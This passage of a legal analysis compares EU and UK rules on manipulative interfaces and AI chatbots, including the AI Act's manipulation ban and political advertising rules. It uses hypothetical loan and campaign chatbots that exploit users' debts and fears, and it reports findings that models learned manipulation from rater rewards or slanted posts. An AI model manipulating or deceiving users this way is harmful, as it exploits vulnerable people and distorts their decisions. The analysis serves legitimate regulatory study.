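Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". Unlike the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it does not require the decision to be about a product, so a social network could violate it with an interface that steered people away from following opposition politicians.

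But Article 25 binds only platforms, and it exempts most small ones. It applies to how a platform builds its interface, not to what other people, including campaigns, say there.

Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. Read literally, this removes most manipulation of buyers from the article's scope, since the directive covers almost anything a trader does to sell to consumers. It also removes much of what platforms do to obtain personal data. Manipulation of political choices may therefore make up a larger share of what Article 25 still covers than the drafters expected, although the exclusion's boundary is disputed.

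Article 26 of the same law bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. The law defines an advertisement as information that promotes someone's message for commercial or non-commercial purposes, so the ban applies equally to a lender's advertisement and a political party's.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (COM(2026) 1100, 11 November 2026) would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal could change considerably before it becomes law. It would keep the directive's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its list of banned practices, and add new duties for digital selling. Breaching any of those duties would automatically count as an unfair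 practice. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives 2030 as the latest planned date for the whole act to be binding.

Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, it would apply to the lender's own website. But it refers to economic behaviour, whereas Article 25 protects free and informed decisions of any kind.

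A new part of the blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs outright, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 banned practices in the full list and mentions another design, which presents refusal as the wrong choice. An AI companion that acts hurt when its user declines a loan arguably does this too, but it is unclear how far rules written for buttons and pop-ups would apply to what a chatbot says. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, had asked for an explicit ban on "emotionally manipulative framing".

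The Commission could add deceptive designs to the blacklist without new legislation. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this power but says it should cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a legal argument over the power, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

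#### Vulnerable people and profiling

Article 5(3) would change who counts as vulnerable by adding "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to disability, age and credulity. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as from belonging to a group. The change could help a borrower who is behind on the rent, but only if the borrower's circumstances are grave enough to impair judgement. Many people who are tired, lonely or short of money would not meet that standard, though a chatbot could exploit them. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, argues that vulnerability online depends on such passing conditions, which companies can observe and adapt to.

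The limits on profiling are also narrow. Article 12 would ban advertisements based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses the GDPR's special categories of data. Those categories include health, religion and political opinions but not debt, so a guess that someone is behind on the rent falls outside them. Article 12 contains no general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, although the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option had included one.

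Article 13 would bar traders from using profiling to set personalised prices in a way reasonably likely to cause harm, if they knew with reasonable certainty that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. This might stop the lender from charging the anxious borrower a higher rate than others. But traders would not have to process extra data to identify vulnerable consumers, so a lender would have some reason to avoid learning who they are.

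#### AI agents and addictive features

The rules on AI agents, in Articles 26 and 27, mostly concern software that buys on a consumer's behalf. According to Dolejš, a trader offering such an agent would have to let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only some or none, and change that choice at any time. Christoph Busch, a law professor, sees the duty to inform consumers about these agents as a way to stop the agents from becoming "double agents". The articles would do more for a customer whose shopping agent secretly favoured certain sellers than for one whose lender's chatbot played on their fears. The general rules on unfair practices would still govern the lender's chatbot.

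Article 17 is more relevant to companion apps. It covers features that encourage compulsive use, including endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI, and would require traders to let people switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal calls this too weak. The Commission considered having traders turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because of its effect on business models. However, 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured an opt-in. She compares the off switch to cookie banners, which make users work through tiresome menus to protect themselves, and worries that companies accused of manipulation could cite the switch in their defence.

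Sibony and colleagues point to Article 29 of the proposal, which would address part of this concern by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital duties. The ban should cover an off switch hidden five menus deep. It would not help people who never think to look for one, and someone deeply attached to a companion chatbot may be among the least likely to switch it off.

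The Commission could investigate some infringements that affect consumers across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For coordinated cases that national authorities handle, national law would have to allow maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Existing exceptions for financial services would remain, so member states could keep stricter rules for lenders.

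### Where a campaign falls outside

British law is similar. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced the UK's version of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in April 2025, also applies to traders who promote or supply products. It already recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, even if they have not suffered a grave misfortune. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

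Rule 7.1 of the UK's advertising code for non-broadcast media exempts claims whose "principal function is to influence voters" in an election or referendum. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, can therefore rule that a lender's online advertisement is misleading, but not a political party's. The code applied some rules to political advertisements until 1999. The industry withdrew those rules partly because rulings on election complaints would often arrive after the vote, and partly because the parties had not all agreed to follow the code. The code still covers government advertising, except when it concerns party policy. Parliament bans political advertising on television and radio.

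In the other laws, a campaign's appeal for votes falls outside because of ordinary definitions, as the table shows.

| Law | Whom it binds | What the conduct must concern | A campaign chatbot that asks only for votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | People and businesses, but not genuine non-profits | Commerce; for deception, a decision about a product or service | Outside |
| New York and California companion laws | Operators of companion chatbots | A sustained, human-like relationship | Covered only if it acts as a companion |
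| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders | Promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers | Outside |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Users' free and informed decisions | Outside, unless a platform's own interface manipulates users |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | Deceiving or manipulating consumers, or distorting their economic behaviour | Outside |
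| UK consumer law | Traders | Promoting or supplying a product | Outside |
| UK non-broadcast advertising code | Advertisers | Marketing, except claims mainly meant to influence voters | Expressly exempt |

Calling a voter a consumer would not by itself close this gap, because the campaign would also have to be a trader and the vote would have to concern a product. Before the Commission published its proposal, DSA Observatory (2026) recommended widening the idea of a commercial practice to include all the influences and designs that a "citizen-consumer" meets online. The Commission instead confined its new rules to practices between businesses and consumers.

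A legislature can cover both commerce and politics by naming them in a statute. A California statute in force since 2019 prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to encourage a purchase or "to influence a vote in an election". It applies only where someone intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity, so it would not stop a bot clearly identified as a chatbot from exploiting a user's fears.

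Consumer law can also apply to political persuasion when a campaign works through a company. A party is normally a trader when it sells T-shirts, but its appeals for votes are separate from that trade. A companion app is always a trader because it supplies a service to its users. If it secretly took a party's money to steer their votes, an authority could argue that it had misled them about that service. The FTC's proposal on steered outputs relies on similar reasoning, and the Digital Fairness Act would make the European version easier to argue, because Article 3(3) confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. The authority would still have to show that the secret was likely to affect whether people kept using the app, but not that the steering changed anyone's vote.

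## The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI systems, whether or not anyone is selling anything. It can therefore apply to a political campaign's chatbot, which consumer law doesn't cover. But the manipulation must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, which is much easier to show when it leads someone to take out a bad loan than when it distorts their vote.

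The ban applies only to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must impair people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
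4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the harm through the changed behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official explanation of the ban. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the Act's bans narrowly, partly because they carry its highest fines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They are still the current guidance on manipulation. The Commission's page on the AI Act still referred readers to them in October 2026, and the newer guidelines announced in the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations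 for providers and deployers* (2026) deal with disclosure and labelling.

### What changed after the 2021 draft

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, banned only AI systems that used subliminal techniques and were intended to change people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the negotiators extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects and harm to groups. The European Parliament also had financial and economic harm added.

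Neither chatbot would have breached the draft, because both send ordinary text that the user can read. The borrower's loss of money also would not have counted as harm. The final version can apply to readable text and can count financial loss as harm, which removes both obstacles to banning the loan chatbot. The harm requirement is still an obstacle to banning the campaign chatbot, because the voter has not lost any money.

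### Who the ban binds and which techniques it covers

The ban applies to providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. The lender and the campaign are deployers, and the company that supplied their chatbots is a provider. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, and to forbid it in their terms of use. People who use a chatbot for purely personal reasons have no duties as deployers, but the provider's duties still apply. The ban also covers systems released as free, open-source software.

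Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The usual examples are images shown too briefly to notice and sounds hidden beneath other sounds. The European Commission also lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss something else. A broad reading of misdirection could cover a chatbot that makes thirty true statements about a loan's speed and none about its cost, or one that mentions a politician's votes only when the user will like them. But borrowers know that loans cost money and voters know that campaigns are selective, so an authority would struggle to show that they were unaware of the omission.

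The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. One example in the guidelines is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to a person's data or vulnerabilities, as both chatbots did with the overdue rent.

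The Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, extend the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. A companion chatbot's guilt trip could therefore fall under the ban, although Susser and colleagues count only hidden influence as manipulation.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. Language models also produce false statements by accident, known as hallucinations. The European Commission says these may fall outside the ban if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections.

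A campaign whose chatbot invented a vote to cut pensions could not easily use this exception, even if the provider had clearly warned users about errors. A lender whose chatbot invented a "no fees" offer would have a better chance, because finance is not among the examples. This is a rare point on which the guidelines are stricter about politics than about selling. Even without the exception, the campaign would be in breach only if the invented vote distorted decisions and caused significant harm.

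### Why the ban does not require intent

The ban covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and subliminal techniques are only one of three alternatives. The European Commission says that intent is sufficient but not necessary. Some critics describe the ban as narrower than this. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a critique of how EU law deals with errors by language models, write that it covers manipulation "only where it is intentional, subliminal, and causes appreciable harm".

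The Commission also applies the ban to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because the people who judge its answers give higher ratings when it uses them. One of the models in El and Zou's experiment became less truthful in much the same way.

Li and colleagues have a stronger case when they worry that the word "purposefully" requires absolute proof of a manipulative purpose. The reference to effects applies to the distortion of behaviour, so a court could still decide that the technique itself must have a purpose. The Commission avoids this problem by accepting a purpose that belongs to the system, including one that nobody programmed into it, but the Court of Justice might not accept such a generous reading. The problem may not arise for deceptive techniques, because the Commission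 treats them as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply.

The ban also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the system's provider took appropriate measures wherever significant harm was reasonably likely. In practice, this makes the test whether the provider took enough care rather than what its motive was, much like the standard that some philosophers propose for designers. A provider would have a defence if it tested its sales chatbot for manipulation and corrected what it found, but not if it rewarded the chatbot for signed contracts and never checked how it obtained them.

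Li and colleagues also argue that the ban misses outputs that are accurate but misleading, such as flattery or a one-sided selection of facts. The guidelines partly address this by citing the Court of Justice's view that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. But many such outputs would still fall outside the ban because their harm is too small or too hard to show.

### When influence distorts a decision

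The European Commission suggests drawing on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive to interpret material distortion. An authority would have to show that a technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the targeted group, but not that it had actually changed anyone's decision. If the messages are too personalised for that average to be a good guide, the authority may consider particular individuals instead. It could then ask how the line about sleeping tonight would affect someone who is behind on the rent. That question is harder to ask under consumer law, which uses the average customer as its standard.

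The impairment must be substantial, and it can include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. This matters in politics because campaigns usually try to change what people think before they change how people vote. But a new opinion is not enough, since the ban also requires a changed decision. A voter who comes to dislike a candidate after talking to the chatbot but still votes for that candidate has not made the kind of decision the ban describes.

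The Commission says that an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour. An authority could list what borrowers need to understand, but it could not do the same for voters without taking sides. It also could not use the case law on consumers to define the average voter.

### Lawful persuasion

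The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes this as influence that is open about the AI system's aims and workings, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to judge and choose for themselves. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. People may also consent to subliminal techniques, for example in a language-learning program that explains what it is doing and lets users decide whether to take part.

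The Commission regards it as manipulation when an AI system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Timing a loan offer for when an anxious tenant is most distressed is very close to that. Common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves. A bank is also not exploiting customers if its AI system uses their age or financial situation to offer them fairer and more suitable loans, in line with the relevant laws.

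The guidelines contain no matching statement that ordinary political campaigning is legitimate, and some of their tests for persuasion work badly in politics. The Commission says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. An authority could apply that test to the sale of a loan, but it could not apply it neutrally to an appeal for votes.

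The Commission also treats compliance with other laws as a sign that persuasion is lawful. For political advertisements, it refers to the Political Advertising Regulation, whose rules on consent and personal data should help keep voter targeting within the limits of lawful persuasion. This suggests the Commission thinks targeted political advertising can exceed those limits. But it also means a campaign can gain some protection by handling voters' data properly, regardless of what its chatbot tells them.

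### What counts as significant harm

The AI Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission's guidelines list four main types: physical, psychological, financial and economic. A chatbot that encourages suicide can cause physical harm. Psychological harm can build up slowly, for instance when a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent. The guidelines' examples of financial harm include a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. Wider harm to society may sometimes add to these harms.

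To judge whether harm is significant, authorities should consider its severity, the context, any cumulative effects, how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. Even so, the Commission says that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case".

The ban can apply before any harm has happened, if a provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and did not take appropriate steps to prevent it. Harm from outside causes that they could not foresee or control does not count. If a borrower defaulted because of an unexpected illness, for example, the lender could argue that the chatbot had not caused that part of the loss.

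Unlike consumer law, the ban protects everyone, not only consumers, and covers more than economic harm. But it also has a threshold of significant harm, which consumer law lacks, so an authority would usually find consumer law easier to use against the loan chatbot. The campaign chatbot has to be judged by the ban's stricter test because consumer law does not cover it.

The Act's requirement of significant harm also suits commercial cases better than political ones. A bad purchase tends to cause the types of harm on the Commission's list and leave a record of what the person lost, while a vote distorted by manipulation usually does neither.

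### A worked example

Suppose a lender's chatbot manipulates 1,000 people into taking loans that leave each of them €3,000 worse off. A campaign chatbot uses the same technique on 100,000 voters, and 3% of them switch from candidate A to candidate B. B wins by 52,000 votes to 48,000, whereas A would have won by 51,000 to 49,000 without the chatbot.

| | Loan chatbot | Campaign chatbot |
|---|---|---|
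| People who decided differently | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Effect on each of them | A loss of €3,000 | A changed vote, with no loss of money or health |
| Combined effect | A loss of €3 million | A different winner |
| Evidence | Contracts, payments and competitors' prices | An estimate from comparing groups of voters, since ballots are secret |
| Possible remedy | Cancelling the loans or paying compensation | None for the individual voter |

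The loan chatbot probably meets the harm condition. For someone already behind on the rent, €3,000 is a serious loss that the lender could have foreseen. The campaign chatbot changed three times as many decisions as the loan chatbot and changed the result of an election, but an authority could not identify any voter who was clearly worse off.

This problem arises partly because the harm is spread thinly, which can happen in commerce too. If the lender had taken the same €3 million from 100,000 people, each would have lost €30. Under the Commission's guidelines, that would probably not be significant harm, because each person's loss would be too small. American law is more flexible, since the FTC can treat a small loss to many people as a substantial injury.

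### Whether a distorted vote is harm

The harm condition can be read in two ways for the campaign chatbot. On the narrow reading, a distorted vote is not significant harm unless it comes with one of the four types of harm on the Commission's list. Damage to democracy may make such harm worse but is not enough on its own. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that automated profiling for political targeting could have a "significant effect" on citizens under data protection law without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

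The European Commission's examples of significant harm support this reading, since none of them is a distorted vote. The most political ones involve a chatbot that pushes discontented migrants towards extremism and violence, and another that spreads misinformation or hate speech among vulnerable groups, possibly leading to injuries and deaths.

On the broad reading, manipulating the outcome of an election harms the voters as a group. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups without limiting the type of harm, and the Act's aims include protecting democracy. The Commission tells authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects, the scale of the harm and whether it can be reversed. In its discussion of hallucinations, it also names elections as a context where "serious harmful consequences are likely to occur", which suggests that a distorted election can count as harm.

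The narrow reading fits the Commission's guidelines better as a whole, mainly because they require material effects on individuals, but the broad reading has more support in the Act itself. The Court of Justice will ultimately decide how to interpret the Act, and it need not defer to the guidelines.

Until then, an authority would take less risk by choosing political cases that involve a conventional type of harm. If a campaign's chatbot manipulated 1,000 supporters into repeat donations that cost them €3,000 each, their financial loss would be the same as the borrowers'. A chatbot that terrified people into staying away from the polls might cause psychological harm. The hardest chatbot to bring under the ban would be one that changes votes without costing anyone money or frightening them, even though it could decide an election.

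### Vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems from taking advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but authorities do not have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, the European Commission explains, these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

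The provision could help the borrower. A specific economic situation can be temporary, and the Commission's examples include unemployment and over-indebtedness. One of its examples of exploitation is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are desperate for money. A single late rent payment might not put the borrower in such a group, but long-standing debts probably would.

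Grievances and loneliness do not count as vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can experience them. That provision would therefore not cover a campaign that exploited a voter's resentment of banks or a companion app that exploited a user's loneliness, although Article 5(1)(a) could still apply to both. A campaign that targeted people because they were heavily in debt could meet the vulnerability condition, but an authority would still have to show significant harm.

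### Disclosure and labelling under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act is easier to apply to politics because it does not require harm. It has four main duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026:

- Providers must design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-made or AI-altered content so that software can detect it.
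- Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Neither chatbot could lawfully pose as a human adviser or volunteer. Deepfakes of a rival candidate quitting the race or a celebrity praising a loan would need labels. Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 do not need to be labelled, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

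The rule on labelling AI-generated text has a large exception for text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it (quoted in Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*). A campaign could publish an AI-written article without a label if a member of staff checked it and the campaign took responsibility. Private messages to individual voters may not count as published text, although the campaign's chatbot would still have to identify itself as AI.

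A user may know that a chatbot is AI without knowing that it has inferred they are behind on rent. Article 50 does not require the lender or campaign using the chatbot to disclose this inference or explain why the conversation keeps returning to money. Li and colleagues argue that users can rarely judge an answer's credibility from a label, and that brief warnings about possible mistakes protect companies more than users.

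The European Commission sees labels as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that people may sometimes be deceived despite them. The ban on manipulation can still apply in those cases if the system meets the ban's other conditions. Failing to label a deepfake can breach both Article 50 and the ban.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are built into other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among these risks, alongside chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

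The Act treats a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. As Tsirtsis and colleagues explain, the model's provider must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in more detail how providers can meet these duties.

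These duties could deal with political manipulation more directly than the ban does. A provider has to look for the risk in advance, so a regulator can act without finding a voter who has suffered significant harm. But the duties bind the company that made the model, not the lender or campaign that wrote its instructions. If a provider finds that its model can manipulate voters and adds safeguards, a campaign might still find a way around them.

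Li and colleagues criticise the use of computing power to decide which models are risky, because smaller models may be just as able to produce misleading or manipulative content. El and Zou's results, which came from small models, support this. Li and colleagues also object that the Code's list of systemic risks includes election interference but omits hallucination, which they consider more pervasive.

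#### Small biases that spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a type of influence that may fall outside both the ban and the duties on systemic risk. They asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on disputed topics without changing their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism.

The researchers then modelled how such shifts might spread through a social network. In their model, people's opinions depend partly on their original views and partly on what others appear to think after the AI has edited their posts. In a simple version, everyone gives the same weight, λ, to their original view, and the AI keeps a share, m, of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own. The long-run shift in average opinion is then larger than the AI's initial nudge by a factor of

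(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

If people give 30% of the weight to their original views and the AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way towards its own, the final shift is about 1.9 times the initial one. In simulations based on real networks, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. These results come from a model, not from measurements of real users, but they show how an edit too slight to harm any individual could still have a large effect on a population.

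A platform can also bias a model through its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the post's view about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion than when it defended abortion rights. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", they no longer found a statistically significant bias.

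The researchers conclude that EU law probably allows biases like these. They doubt that regulators would treat them as a systemic risk, and note that the Act's high-risk category for systems intended to influence votes would not apply to tools with another purpose. They do not consider the ban in Article 5, but its harm condition would also be hard to meet, since each reader sees only a slightly slanted post. They may be too pessimistic about systemic risk, because regulators could treat large-scale steering of opinion as harmful manipulation. They describe the Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on manipulation have applied since February 2025.

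### Who enforces the rules

Enforcement of the bans, the disclosure duties and the rules for general-purpose models formally began on 2 August 2026. The rules for these models had already applied for a year, but Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate companies, order them to make changes or fine them until that date.

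The AI Office now supervises the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is less than half the maximum for breaching the ban on manipulation. A company that fails to assess its model's ability to manipulate people therefore risks a smaller fine than one whose system manipulates people and causes significant harm.

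Who enforces the ban and Article 50 depends on who built the chatbot and where it runs. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office is responsible if the same company supplies both the chatbot and its underlying model, or if the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities are responsible for most other systems. They would handle both the lender's case and the campaign's if each ran its chatbot outside those platforms and search engines and had bought it from a firm that built it on another company's model.

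The regulators are short of staff and slow to organise. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office's online complaints tool covers only systems that the office supervises itself. Borrowers and voters with complaints about most other chatbots will have to find the right authority in their own country.

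## Election rules on AI-made and AI-targeted persuasion

Election law covers campaign chatbots, which consumer law leaves out. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it rarely requires an authority to show that a voter suffered significant harm. But most election rules deal with who paid for a message, whose data shaped it, or whether it shows something that never happened, and very few address whether it weakens people's ability to decide for themselves.

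### What counts as political advertising in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), known as the Political Advertising Regulation, took full effect on 10 October 2025. It treats a message as political advertising if it meets two conditions. First, the message must be of a kind that people normally pay for, come from an organisation's own staff, or belong to a series of advertisements under a contract. Second, it must either come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws.

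Almost any message from a political actor passes the second test unless it is purely private or purely commercial. The European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) gives a candidate's announcement of a daughter's wedding as an example of a private message. For messages from anyone else, there must be a clear and substantial link between the message and its potential to influence the vote. Authorities consider the message's content, timing, audience and sponsor, and they can't infer that it was designed to influence an election just because it did.

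A business's conversation with a customer can therefore fall under both commercial and political advertising rules. If the loan chatbot urged borrowers to vote against a party that wanted to cap interest rates, that message would probably be political advertising. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive would still apply to the sales pitch around it.

The regulation excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity. It also excludes journalism and other editorial content, unless a third party has paid for it.

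### Labels, notices and limits on targeting

Anyone who publishes political advertisements as a service must label them. The label must show the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, the election concerned, and whether the advertiser used targeting. A longer transparency notice must give the amounts paid, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside the EU. In the three months before a vote, companies may sell political advertising services for that vote only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote in it, or EU organisations not under foreign control.

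The rules restrict online targeting as well as requiring disclosure. A campaign may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data from them and they separately and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not use profiling based on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. Guesses count as sensitive data even when they are wrong, so a campaign may not use harmless-looking data to sort people by their presumed politics. Campaigns also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Newsletters to members and subscribers are exempt if the sender does not select among the recipients.

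A political campaign is not allowed to use bought data for online targeting, whereas a lender may be able to buy data about potential customers from a broker if it has a legal basis under the GDPR.

Campaigns that target people must also explain how they targeted them, including whether they used an AI system, and publish the results of a yearly risk assessment. Fines for breaking the labelling rules can reach 6% of the sponsor's or service provider's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities enforce the targeting rules and can impose the GDPR's highest fines. Many breaches count as particularly serious if they occur in the month before a vote.

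None of these duties depends on whether a message manipulates anyone. Article 2(2) does not regulate the content of political advertisements, as the European Commission's *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025) confirms. According to the draft guidance, the regulation also does not cover whether messages are factually correct.

The omission is striking because the legislators clearly had manipulation in mind. The European Union warns in a recital that campaigns can exploit people's vulnerabilities by showing them advertisements when they will be most sensitive to a message. A late-night text about overdue rent fits that description. The European Union also mentions a right "not to be manipulated" in the same recital, but the articles protect that right only indirectly, by restricting the data a campaign can use.

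Manipulation does matter when a campaign asks voters to consent to targeting. Under the regulation's recitals, the campaign may not obtain consent through pre-ticked boxes, repeated requests or other deceptive designs. Once voters have agreed, the regulation does not limit what the campaign tells them.

The EU's limited powers help explain this. The regulation is based on treaty articles about the internal market and data protection, and it leaves the conduct of campaigns to national law.

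### How the regulation applies to chatbots

A campaign that runs a chatbot on its own website with its own staff is advertising in-house. According to the recitals, only the targeting rules apply to in-house work, so the chatbot does not need a label or a transparency notice. The draft guidance takes the same view of a party that posts on its own social media account, even if it paid a public relations firm to prepare the post. The AI Act would still require the chatbot to identify itself as AI.

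The position changes if the campaign pays someone else to deliver the messages. A company that texts voters on its behalf would probably be publishing political advertising and have to label it. The chatbot supplier's status is less clear, because the regulation exempts purely ancillary services, including computer services, that have no direct influence on the content. This exemption covers a firm that only keeps the website running, but it fits a firm whose model writes every sentence much less well, although that firm could argue that the campaign's instructions determine what the model writes.

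It is also unclear when a chat reply counts as targeting, which the regulation defines as using personal data to address an advertisement only to a specific person or group, or to exclude them. The line about rent seems to fit this definition, since it reaches one voter because of what that voter typed. A campaign could respond that its chatbot selected which argument to make, not who would receive it. This defence is weaker if the campaign texted the voter first, as in the opening example.

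If tailoring replies counts as targeting, many campaign chatbots could break the rules. Overdue rent is not sensitive data, so a campaign could refer to it with the voter's explicit consent, provided that an inference counts as data collected from the voter. But a voter's resentment of banks may reveal a political opinion, which is sensitive data. Lee and colleagues found that a language model could often tell Republicans from Democrats from their comments on other subjects, and a conversation about an election reveals far more. A chatbot that adapts its case to the user's apparent politics might therefore break the rules even if the user consents.

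The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is responsible for writing guidelines on these rules. It was still preparing them in March 2026, when it asked people in the industry how they distinguish permissible personalisation from prohibited profiling and how they use AI in targeting (EDPB, 2026).

An ordinary chatbot's answer to a question about whom to vote for is usually not political advertising, because no political actor is behind it and nobody designed it to influence the vote. If a party paid to appear in the answer, the regulation would apply much as it does to sponsored search results. The draft guidance lists companies among those that can advertise in-house, so if an AI company secretly instructed its chatbot to favour a party, the slanted answers could count as political advertising and still need no label.

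| Who is behind the message | Is it political advertising? | Does it need a label? | Do the targeting limits apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign using its own staff and website | Yes | No | Yes, if tailored replies count as targeting |
| A party that pays to appear in another company's chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the placement uses personal data |
| An AI company that instructs its chatbot to favour a party | Probably | No | Only if it uses personal data to choose who gets the slanted answers |
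| Nobody: the slant is an accident of training | No | No | No |

### After Google and Meta left

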